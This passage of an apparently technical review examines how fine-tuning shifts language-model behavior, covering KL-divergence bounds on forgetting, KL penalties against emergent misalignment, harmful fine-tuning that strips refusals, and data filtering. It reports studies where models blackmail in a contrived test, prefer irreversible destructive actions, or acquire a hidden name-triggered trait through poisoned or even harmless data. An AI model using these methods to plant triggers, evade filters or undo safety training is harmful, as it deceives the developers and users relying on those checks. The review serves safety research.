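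However, they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. Across models, methods and tasks the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain 27 percent of the variation. In some comparisons, higher KL divergence came with less forgetting. The table gives KL(p‖q) on the new task and the average loss on other tasks for two small models trained on general knowledge questions.

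| Model and training method | KL divergence (nats) | Loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT on its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RL | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL | 0.4 | 0.5 |

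In both models, the SFT run with the larger KL divergence caused less forgetting. The relationship between divergence and forgetting also differs between tasks. RL on the arithmetic puzzles moved the Llama model by 70.6 nats without hurting its performance elsewhere, while training on general knowledge moved the Qwen model by 3.0 nats and lowered its performance elsewhere by 14 points. Some of this difference may come from response length, since KL divergence adds up over tokens. RL had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task these two models learned, so KL divergence separated RL from SFT well even though it predicted the amount of forgetting poorly.

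The rows for SFT on a model's own correct answers are also a problem for the theory. Those answers are a sample from the closest target in the calculation above, yet the Llama model ended up 39.3 nats away and forgot far more than with RL. Training toward a nearby target evidently doesn't keep a model near it. One likely reason is that training repeatedly on a few fixed responses pulls the model toward their exact wording. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model write new responses before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing during SFT. A data rule that allows only the model's own correct answers would therefore have to specify when the model wrote them.

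Other work from 2026 also leaves the link between KL divergence and forgetting unsettled. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four models on documents containing new facts. Forgetting rose moderately with KL divergence for invented news stories, but for biomedical texts the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was based on only six points, so neither result is strong. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives further results from this link but lists it as an assumption.

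A theoretical argument supports RL's mildness in a simplified setting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of an old component, which holds prior knowledge, and a new one. If the old component is already correct, the pressure RL puts on it shrinks exponentially as the two move apart, because they overlap less. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 share 4.6 percent of their area if their centers are 4 apart, and about 0.006 percent if they are 8 apart. But each component has its own parameters, whereas all of a neural network's behavior depends on shared weights. And in simulations of the simplified setting by Chen, Razin and colleagues, RL still began to forget when the new target was far from where the new component started.

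In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that RL can cause forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and reading financial charts. With the RL method that learned best, average accuracy on the five tasks fell from 70.1 percent when tested right after each task to 55.9 percent at the end of the sequence. Scores on general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 50.9 percent. The drops were larger with SFT, from 62.8 to 40.3 percent on the five tasks and to 44.9 percent on the general benchmarks.

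### What an average over training prompts leaves out

Pinsker's inequality holds for averages over prompts as well as for single prompts, because the average of several square roots is never larger than the square root of the average:

average TV ≤ √(average KL / 2)

If the average KL divergence over whole responses is 0.02 nats, the probability of any response or set of responses changes by at most 10 percentage points on average. This bound holds whatever data the developer used, but it covers only the distribution of prompts the developer averaged over.

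Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is of a rare kind, such as a question about overdoses in a set of chemistry questions. If the model has not changed on the other 999, an average divergence of 0.02 nats allows a divergence of 20 nats on the rare kind, because 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. With KL(q‖p), 20 nats is enough for the model to always give a response that the starting model gave about once in 485 million tries. A developer who checked a random sample of 100 prompts would probably not notice, since the sample has a 90 percent chance of containing none of the rare kind. Prompts that never occur in the training distribution do not affect the average, so it does not limit how much the model can change on them.

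The bound extends to other uses of the model if they resemble the training data closely enough. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in ordinary use as in training, the average KL divergence in ordinary use is at most c times the training average. With c = 10, a training average of 0.02 nats means an average of at most 0.2 nats in ordinary use, and the limit on average total variation rises from 0.1 to about 0.32. For a model trained only on chemistry questions and then used for everything, no finite c exists.

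KL divergence on the new task most likely predicts forgetting as often as it does because it tracks how much the shared weights have changed in ways that affect behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger change in KL divergence also pointed more strongly in the direction that increased the loss on the old task. But the two-weight model from the opening section shows that this measure can fail. The updates (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) have exactly the same effect on the training input, so KL divergence measured there is the same for both, yet the second moves the bystander ten times as far. A developer who compares similar training runs may still get good forecasts from KL divergence on the training task, because ordinary training rarely produces updates like the second.

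### Bounds that need the old prompts

Luo and colleagues get a guarantee about old tasks by measuring the divergence on old prompts. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible score, H the maximum number of tokens in a response, and k the average KL divergence per token, measured along the old model's responses to the old prompts. Then

|change in average score| ≤ B √(Hk/2)

For scores between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 500 tokens, k must be at most 0.00004 nats to keep the change within 10 percentage points. Developers also often lack the old prompts because of cost or privacy. Luo and colleagues therefore use a method, related to elastic weight consolidation, that penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It raised the final average on the five tasks from 55.9 to 67.3 percent, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the change.

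In *On-Policy Replay*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues quote a bound that looks much stronger for small updates:

increase in old-task loss ≤ C × (average KL on old prompts)

C is a constant, and the full statement adds a remainder that shrinks faster than the square of the step. They credit the bound to Shenfeld and colleagues, whose paper *RL's Razor* instead reports an empirical relationship measured on prompts from the new task.

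The linear form also fails in general. As in the derivation of elastic weight consolidation, KL divergence grows with the square of a small step because its slope at the starting weights is zero. The old-task loss can rise in direct proportion to the step unless the model is at a minimum of that loss, where its slope is also zero. For small enough steps, that increase exceeds any fixed multiple of the KL divergence, and the remainder is too small to make up the difference.

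For example, suppose the correct answer to an old question has a probability of 0.8. If an update lowers this to 0.79, the loss rises by about 0.0126 and the KL divergence is about 0.00031 nats, so C would have to be at least 41. If the update lowers it only to 0.799, the loss rises by 0.00125 and the divergence is about 0.0000031 nats, so C would have to be at least 400. Each tenfold reduction in the probability change makes the required C about ten times as large. Pinsker's inequality holds in both cases. For the larger change, it gives an upper bound of 0.0124 on the change in probability, and the actual change is 0.01.

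The linear form can be right when the starting model already reproduces the old data's distribution of answers, because the rise in loss is then itself a KL divergence. At best, this condition is roughly met for a task the model has just finished learning. It is a poor approximation for a task from several updates ago, or for general abilities that no recent training targeted. In those cases the possible damage scales with the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the damage means cutting the divergence to a quarter.

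### KL penalties against broad misalignment

An obvious way to keep the KL divergence from the starting model small is to add it to the training loss as a penalty. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without this penalty, computed on the training examples. They used separate datasets of insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the field of the training data.

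| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Trained field, no penalty | Trained field, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least 90 percent of the broad misalignment in every case, but only 31 to 62 percent of the misbehavior the model was directly trained to show. It evidently did more than slow all learning equally, although each figure comes from a single run. A penalty on the distance between the two models' activations had almost no effect.

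The result is encouraging, but it does not amount to a bound. By the argument given for elastic weight consolidation, the final divergence on the training data is at most the starting loss divided by the strength of the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues used a strength of 0.1. If the starting loss were 1 nat per token, the limit would be 10 nats per token, which rules out almost nothing. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which a KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but the misalignment emerged after a little further training without the penalty. A developer who releases the weights cannot control whether later training includes the penalty.

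How much the penalty limits new learning depends on how much the model has to change to do the task. Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 percent, the same as before training. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalty didn't lower accuracy, which was 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without. When they used RL to teach a smaller model grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without the penalty and to 87.7 percent with it.

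KL penalties have been less effective against forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested instruction following, mathematics and programming, and found about as much forgetting with a penalty as with plain fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues found that a penalty consistently reduced how much models learned from each new task during RL, without reliably improving final accuracy. In *Retaining by Doing*, models trained with RL forgot about as little without a penalty as with one, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

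One explanation is that these penalties apply to the wrong prompts. Usama and Qadir's penalty, which used a separate set of unlabeled prompts, sharply reduced the changes outside the training subject. The form of the objective matters too. Padmanabhan and colleagues had one copy of the model predict a sentence given the earlier part of the document, and trained another copy to make the same prediction without it. They trained only on the KL divergence between the two predictions, so the model never had to imitate the document's text directly. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 5 points in both instruction following and mathematics, compared with nearly 15 and more than 25 points, respectively, under ordinary fine-tuning.

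### Protecting the first few tokens

A penalty interferes less with learning if it applies only where it is needed. For refusals, it may be needed only on the first few words of the response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 percent of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but only 5 percent when the researchers started its responses with "I cannot fulfill". Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens most. Six steps of this training raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88 percent.

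They therefore designed a training objective that holds back changes to the first five tokens. If training has already raised the log-probability of a token by g, the objective multiplies that token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + exp(βg))

At the start of training, g is 0 and the weight w is 1, as in ordinary SFT. The constant β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2, w is 0.54 for the first token, 0.04 for the second to fifth, and 0.90 for later ones. Training then largely stops changing the opening of a response but continues to adjust the rest.

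After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9 percent of requests with ordinary SFT and 4.6 percent with the new objective. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rate was 23.4 percent with ordinary SFT and 3.2 percent with the new objective. Performance on the training task was usually only slightly lower with the new objective than with ordinary SFT, at 50.1 instead of 51.7 on the summaries and 98.5 instead of 99.1 on database queries. In mathematics, however, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 25.5 to 41.7 percent, while the new objective raised it only to 37.4 percent, an improvement about a quarter smaller. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the other model tested, did no worse in mathematics with the new objective than with ordinary SFT.

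Pinsker's inequality is also more useful when applied to only the first five tokens. If those tokens determine whether the model refuses, a divergence of 0.004 nats on each adds up to 0.02 nats, which limits the average change in the refusal rate to 10 percentage points, however long the response is. The new objective doesn't enforce such a limit, because w never reaches zero and depends only on the training examples. It also protects only behavior that the opening words determine. When the researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for the original chat model, it completed the answer 42 percent of the time. In reasoning models, the first five tokens only open the chain of thought, so they probably determine much less. A model that has taken on a 19th-century persona may reveal it anywhere in a response.

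### Many small updates

Limits on total variation distance add up over repeated updates to a model, as Usama and Qadir's certificates do. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first model and the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. Ten updates limited to 0.05 each could therefore change the probability of a behavior by up to 0.5.

KL divergence can be more misleading, because the divergence between the first and last models can be far larger than the sum of the divergences between successive versions. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 1 percent of the time, and each update raises this by one percentage point. After 98 updates, the model complies 99 percent of the time. Each update has a divergence below 0.004 nats, and all 98 add up to about 0.05 nats, but the divergence between the last model and the first is 4.5 nats.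 A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would see only small divergences.

Whether real updates keep pushing in one direction depends on how the training works. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, among them flattery, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. They then trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. With SFT, the traits mostly faded or held steady. Increases were rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in a series that began with 24 examples of the trait but faded almost to nothing in one that began with 26. The increase did not recur in any of ten repeats of the first series with different random seeds. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat responses, the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials.

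Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version better. Each round started from the latest model's weights. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew from round to round under a wide range of settings, and sometimes became extreme. The models usually stayed coherent, although their sentences became shorter.

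DPO has a built-in penalty for moving away from a reference model, but in these experiments the reference was the model at the start of each round. The penalty therefore reset to zero each round, like the checks in the compliance example. Roe and colleagues note that such a penalty may not prevent slow drift in broader tendencies. When they restarted every round from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. In the one exception, the increase ended after the second round. The SFT series normally restarted from the original model too, so the difference between the two methods may be due more to restarting than to SFT itself.

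A developer can catch small changes that add up over successive updates by comparing every version with the original model as well as the previous one, as the FDA recommends for re-trained devices in its guidance on change control plans. A limit on the distance from the original then bounds the total change across all updates, at least on the prompts measured. The limit also leaves less room for each new update, and once a model reaches it, the model can learn something new only by undoing part of an earlier change.

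## Whether removing or adding examples changes behavior as expected

Comparing a new version of a model with the original can show that its behavior has changed, but not which training examples caused the change. Data rules are usually applied by having a person or a program check each example and keep or reject it. This assumes that each example has its own effect, and that removing the example removes the effect. In experiments from 2026, this assumption held for some behaviors and was badly wrong for others.

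### Estimating the effect of one example

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a given behavior. Write f(S) for how often a model shows the behavior after training on the dataset S, and S∖{z} for the same dataset without the example z. The effect of z is then

f(S) − f(S∖{z})

Measuring each example's effect directly would mean retraining the model once for every example, so attribution methods approximate it. Gradient methods like TracIn use the overlap between gradients, and EK-FAC also corrects for the curvature of the loss. Other methods score how closely an example resembles the behavior, without using gradients.

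If the effects of examples added up, a rule that limited the effect of each example would also bound the effect of the whole dataset. For example, if each of 1,000 allowed examples could raise the rate of misaligned answers by at most 0.001 percentage points, together they could raise it by at most 1 percentage point.

But the effect of deleting a group of examples need not equal the sum of their individual effects. Suppose a model learns to put words in bold if at least 50 of its training examples do so, and the dataset contains 1,000 such examples. Deleting any one of them changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero by the definition above. Deleting 900 also changes nothing, but deleting all 1,000 would remove the habit. Two groups of examples can also have almost no effect separately and a large effect together.

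### Filtering a general-purpose dataset

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested whether attribution could find the training examples that cause ordinary chatbot behaviors. They started with the pre-SFT version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To save money, they trained a LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1 percent sample of the model's usual SFT data. They picked seven behaviors that distinguish the model after SFT from the model before it: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favoring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests.

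For each behavior, Rosser and Lee scored every document in several ways. An AI judge read the document and rated how much it might encourage the behavior. They also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to distinguish responses that show the behavior from those that don't. An activation method compared how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on the document with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behavior. The gradient method was EK-FAC. They then deleted the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores, retrained the model and tested it on 100 questions. They repeated this with the top 25 percent, and compared each result with that of deleting the same number of documents at random.

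Except for refusals, deleting the top 10 percent worked no better than deleting documents at random, and deleting 25 percent brought little improvement. The probe seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that training run had evidently gone wrong, because the model also scored like the starting model on all the other behaviors.

The result for validating feelings is especially surprising because only 50 documents in the sample, about 0.2 percent, contained the word "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 documents, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

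Rosser and Lee also trained the model on programming problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviors still appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were less prominent. If programming problems are enough to bring out a habit, deleting a tenth of a mixed dataset will leave plenty of examples that also bring it out. They suspect that the model had already acquired most of these habits before SFT.

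Refusals did not increase after training on programming problems. When Rosser and Lee added the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25 percent for refusal, refusals returned, at a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10 percent. This is good evidence that the filters had found documents that cause refusals.

The experiment was small, and some of the apparent increase in each behavior may have come from the model learning to answer questions. On a separate check of whether answers were usable, the starting model passed 14.5 percent of the time, the model with the LoRA 49 percent, and the published OLMo model 98 percent. The starting model had also trained on data similar to the SFT data at an earlier stage, and filtering the SFT data cannot undo that. When Rosser and Lee repeated two of the tests on a version from before that stage, filtering worked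 somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings.

One reader of the post called its title mildly misleading, and the reply conceded that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. Another reader questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that the model used bold just as often after they stripped the bold markers from training documents. The reader's quick replication, run with the help of an AI model, suggested that removing the markers does reduce bolding if it covers the right documents. The starting model in the replication also used bold 69 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the original, so fine-tuning accounted for a smaller increase. The two tests may have used different kinds of questions, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the original result is weak evidence that filtering fails.

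### The same filters on risky financial advice

Rosser and Lee tested whether the attribution methods were poor, using a dataset where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless chats. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples with the highest scores and trained a model on the other 6,000.

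| Filter | Risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |
| Correct labels | 6,000 | 0.00 |

Using the AI judge worked as well as using the true labels, even though the judge missed 163 risky examples. The test had 800 answers, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent. The judge's instructions were the same as for the OLMo data except for the description of the behavior, so a bad judge probably doesn't explain the failures there.

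Here too, misalignment did not fall in proportion to the number of risky examples removed. Random deletion removed half of the risky examples but reduced misalignment by only a quarter. EK-FAC deleted more risky examples than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment, so either some risky examples matter much more than others or misalignment rates vary a lot between training runs.

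The test was also easier than most real cases because bad financial advice is visible to anyone who reads it, none of the harmless chats taught the same behavior, and Rosser and Lee knew how many examples to delete. A developer who deleted only 3,000 examples would have left at least half of the risky advice in place.

### Replacing responses instead of deleting prompts

Researchers can also test an example's effect by replacing its response instead of deleting the whole example. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported on three unwanted traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. To look for the causes, the researchers kept the training prompts fixed and changed which model wrote the responses. Training a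 student model on a teacher's responses is called distillation.

Researchers trained the pre-SFT version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When a teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the responses, the student doubted the date and blackmailed. These traits did not appear when the student trained on the responses already in the OLMo data, which came from two other models. When Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 were the teachers, the student's scores again tended to follow the teacher's.

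The researchers then looked for smaller groups of prompts that affected the student's behavior. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses to those prompts and OLMo's to the rest was enough to make the student doubt the date, and doing the reverse removed the doubt. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the student doubted the date about as much as when it was trained on all of Gemini's responses. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

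Replacing a response can change a model's behavior much more than deleting it, because the replacement also trains the model to behave differently on that prompt. Suppose the two-weight model from the opening section represents prompts about dates as (3, 0) and all others as (3, 1), and the teacher's responses show a trait at strength 1 on both kinds. If a developer deletes the prompts about dates, the smallest update that fits the others is (0.3, 0.1). The trait still appears at strength 0.9 on questions about dates, because the model represents the two kinds of prompt so similarly. If the developer instead replaces the responses about dates with ones that lack the trait, the update must produce 0 on those prompts and 1 on the others. The only update that fits is (0, 1), which removes the trait from questions about dates but leaves it on the others.

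Google DeepMind's researchers point out that deleting examples to find which ones cause a behavior is suitable when the behavior depends on a few examples, but not when any sufficiently large part of the dataset can produce it, because the remaining examples will still do so.

Replacement is hard to turn into a general rule, however, because the researchers found the relevant groups by guessing what might matter and retraining the model to check. It isn't obvious that roleplay examples should matter so much for blackmail. Blackmail was also easy to introduce, since almost every group of Gemini responses they tried increased it, including responses to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset. Distress, by contrast, depended on which prompts the student trained on and hardly at all on which model had answered them.

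Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), summarize a replication by Conmy, in which distress, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another even after filtering for documents that obviously showed the trait. One experiment used a teacher from Google's Gemma family that blackmails in nearly every run of the test. A student trained on its responses to 20,000 of the OLMo prompts blackmailed 26 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay left the rate at 26 percent, while replacing the responses to them with those of a model that rarely blackmails cut it to 9 percent. (In a smaller student from another family, blackmail did not transfer at all.)

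In the censorship experiment, only 4 of the teacher's 20,000 responses touched on topics that are politically sensitive in China, so a filter had almost nothing to remove. A student trained without those responses still denied about 35 percent of the documented facts in the test, compared with 1 percent before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the rate to about 5 percent. Adding the right examples also helped with refusals in Yong and Bach's experiment, where a filter likewise had almost nothing to remove.

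### Filtering the output of a flawed teacher

Google DeepMind's teachers were ordinary released models. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) instead trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account, over reversible ones, such as suspending it. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks like reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word related to deletion, and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest.

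On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first real action was destructive 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three training runs. In a simulated environment where the actions took effect, 33.9 percent of the student's attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4 percent for the original.

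Some of this increase came from distillation in general rather than from the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues showed this by also training students on the output of a teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. The general effect disappeared once the model could investigate before acting, but the effect of the destructive habit remained.

The filter itself may have contributed. In the three runs with the destructive teacher, it kept only 64, 127 and 245 of the 400 plans, compared with at least 397 in the runs with harmless teachers. Dang and colleagues report that an AI auditor that reads one example at a time can miss a signal that such a filter creates across the dataset. For example, if a filter deletes every plan that mentions a certain option, the model can learn from that option's absence, which no single plan reveals.

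An experiment without a teacher model supports the idea that data selection alone can give a model a preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to predict random numbers, which cannot contain a hidden trait. They used an attribution method to estimate how much each number would push the model toward naming a particular animal as its favorite. Leaving out numbers based on these estimates shifted the model's stated preference in the predicted direction, while leaving out the same share at random did not. The result is preliminary, but it is one of the clearer successes for attribution, on data in which a human reader would find no sign of the preference.

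A developer could also try to stop the teacher from writing telltale material. Kim and Choi (2026) tested this in *A balloon effect* with teachers instructed to love an animal or feel an emotion. The teachers wrote lists in six wordless formats, such as numbers or punctuation. When a character appeared unusually often at some position, the researchers banned it there and had the teacher write again. Another unusually frequent character then appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of the 24 comparison runs with neutral instructions.

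Bans still reduced what a student learned. The widest one cut the measured transfer of the trait to a quarter of its original level, even though the lists written by two teachers with different favorite animals remained 81 percent as different as before. Making the teachers' numbers equally large on average had no effect on transfer. The amount of visible difference a filter removes is therefore a poor guide to how much of the trait it removes. Kim and Choi also halved the transfer by changing the small part of the teacher's network that puts the trait into its output. That method needs access to the teacher, so a developer who receives only the dataset cannot use it.

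### Harmless examples that strengthen an effect

Developers often add ordinary examples to a dataset, hoping to dilute whatever is wrong with it. This can work well. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19 to 25 percent of its answers were misaligned. After they added 30,000 ordinary instructions and responses, the rate was 3.4 to 6.4 percent, about the same as for the original model.

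But the main finding of *Homeopathic Learning*, published in November 2026, is that harmless examples can also make an effect much stronger. One experiment builds on the outdated bird names that gave GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues trained two small models on just 600 requests for a bird species, all from a user called Michael and all answered with an outdated name. The models showed the persona in at most 10 percent of their answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with current names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9 percent in Qwen3-8B and 77.3 percent in Gemma-3-4b-it, while it stayed low for everyone else.

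The automatic judge is lenient and probably inflates these rates, but that would not explain such a large rise. The modern names also do not produce the persona by themselves. In a comparison of datasets with 5,000 examples each, the rate was at most 4.9 percent whether all the names were modern or all were outdated.

The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all mislabeled as 7, and correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network classified 9.8 percent of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5 percent. Adding the same number of correctly labeled images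 of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8 to 6.2 percent. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the differences.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Each training example has two features, the task (naming a bird) and the cue (the name Michael), and a number y for how strongly the response shows the trait. The model chooses a pair of weights w that minimizes

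Σ (y − w · x)² + λ|w|²

where x lists the strengths of the two features and the second term penalizes large weights. The regression assumes that the task is a much stronger feature than the cue, since the cue is only a name.

In an invented example, the task has strength 3 and the cue has strength 1, so every training example with the trait is (3, 1) with y = 1. Because the task and the cue always occur together, the data don't determine which one goes with the trait. With a slight penalty on large weights, training produces very nearly the smallest weights that fit, (0.3, 0.1). Most of the trait then comes from the task, because a stronger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same output. An everyday question from Michael contains the cue without the task, or (0, 1), so the trait appears at strength 0.1, which may be too weak to notice.

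Adding clean examples that have the task but no cue, (3, 0) with y = 0, forces the weight of the task to about 0, because the trait is absent when only the task is present. The weight of the cue then has to rise to about 1 to fit the original examples. Replacing the responses about dates produced the same weights, (0, 1). The model now shows the trait at full strength on an everyday question from Michael. Yet each clean example is correct and harmless, and on bird questions from other users the examples reduce the trait from 0.9 to 0, as a developer would want.

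In this example, the final effect can't be divided into a part from each group of examples. Deleting the clean examples lowers the trait on Michael's everyday questions from 1 to 0.1, and deleting the examples with the trait lowers it from 1 to 0. These drops add up to 1.9, which is more than the whole effect of 1.

Measurements inside a language model fit this account. Clarke and colleagues used number lists that the German-answering teacher had written for a user called Michael. They measured how far training on these lists moved a student's activations in the direction that an instruction to answer in German moves them. The instruction moves them 736 units. Training on the teacher's lists alone moved them 100 units on prompts with the name and 51 on other prompts, and the student never answered in German. Training on a mixture of these lists and ordinary ones moved them 600 units on prompts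 with the name, and the student answered 74 percent of those prompts in German. On prompts with other names, this student's activations moved in a nearly unrelated direction. The teacher's lists therefore affected the student even without the ordinary ones, but too weakly to show in its answers.

The regression is only a partial explanation. It implies that no amount of unmixed data would teach the cue much, but one of the language models learned to answer Michael in German from a large enough set of unmixed lists. Apart from the digit network, all the experiments used small language models and purpose-built datasets, so it is unclear how often ordinary training data would have this effect.

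A single clear case is enough to cause problems for a data rule. Suppose a developer approves datasets by training a model on each separately and measuring the change. The outdated names and the modern ones could each pass a limit of 10 percent, but a model trained on both would far exceed it. A filter that checks examples one at a time has the same weakness. Testing the complete dataset avoids the problem, but only until someone adds more data, even data that is harmless on its own.

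### When filtering works

Filtering has worked best when the unwanted behavior is visible in the examples that teach it and the rest of the data does not teach it too. Risky financial advice meets both conditions. Refusals in the OLMo data appear to as well, since programming problems alone did not produce them. Rosser and colleagues write that an AI judge can work well when the behavior is obvious in the documents, but that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Their method, GradDiff, identified the hidden trait in a dataset built to test such methods, so subtle signals can sometimes be found.

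A filter also has to catch nearly all of the relevant examples if a small number can produce the behavior. Filtering with the judge, which missed 163 of 6,000 risky examples, eliminated the measured misalignment, while filtering with the probe, which missed 1,417, left some misalignment. The number of examples a filter can miss without producing the behavior depends on the behavior and the model, and a developer cannot determine it from the dataset alone.

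Attribution scores may identify influential examples better than a person reading the data can, but computing the best scores can require training on the data first. Long and Paulo got much stronger results with scores from a model already trained on all the numbers than with scores from the starting model. The most influential numbers also varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order. A list of examples to exclude for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

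The most direct way to check a filter, used by Rosser and Lee, is to retrain without the rejected examples and compare the result with a model trained after deleting the same number of examples at random. Without that comparison, a developer could mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of the filter. The check requires at least two training runs for each filter, and more if the results vary between runs.

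## Whether broad effects come from the data or from what the model already contained

When Rosser and Lee trained a model only on programming problems, it still showed most of the habits of a general chatbot, perhaps because it had learned them earlier. Emergent misalignment might have a similar origin. If training on insecure code brings out a harmful character that the model learned from other text, the breadth of the change depends on that character. In that case no rule about the code alone can bound the change, but a measurement of the starting model might.

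### The persona selection model

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during its first and largest phase of training, because predicting text well requires modeling the people who write it and appear in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each example in this later training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

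In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule. Write P(c) for the probability the model gives to character c before fine-tuning. After a training example with prompt x and response y,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

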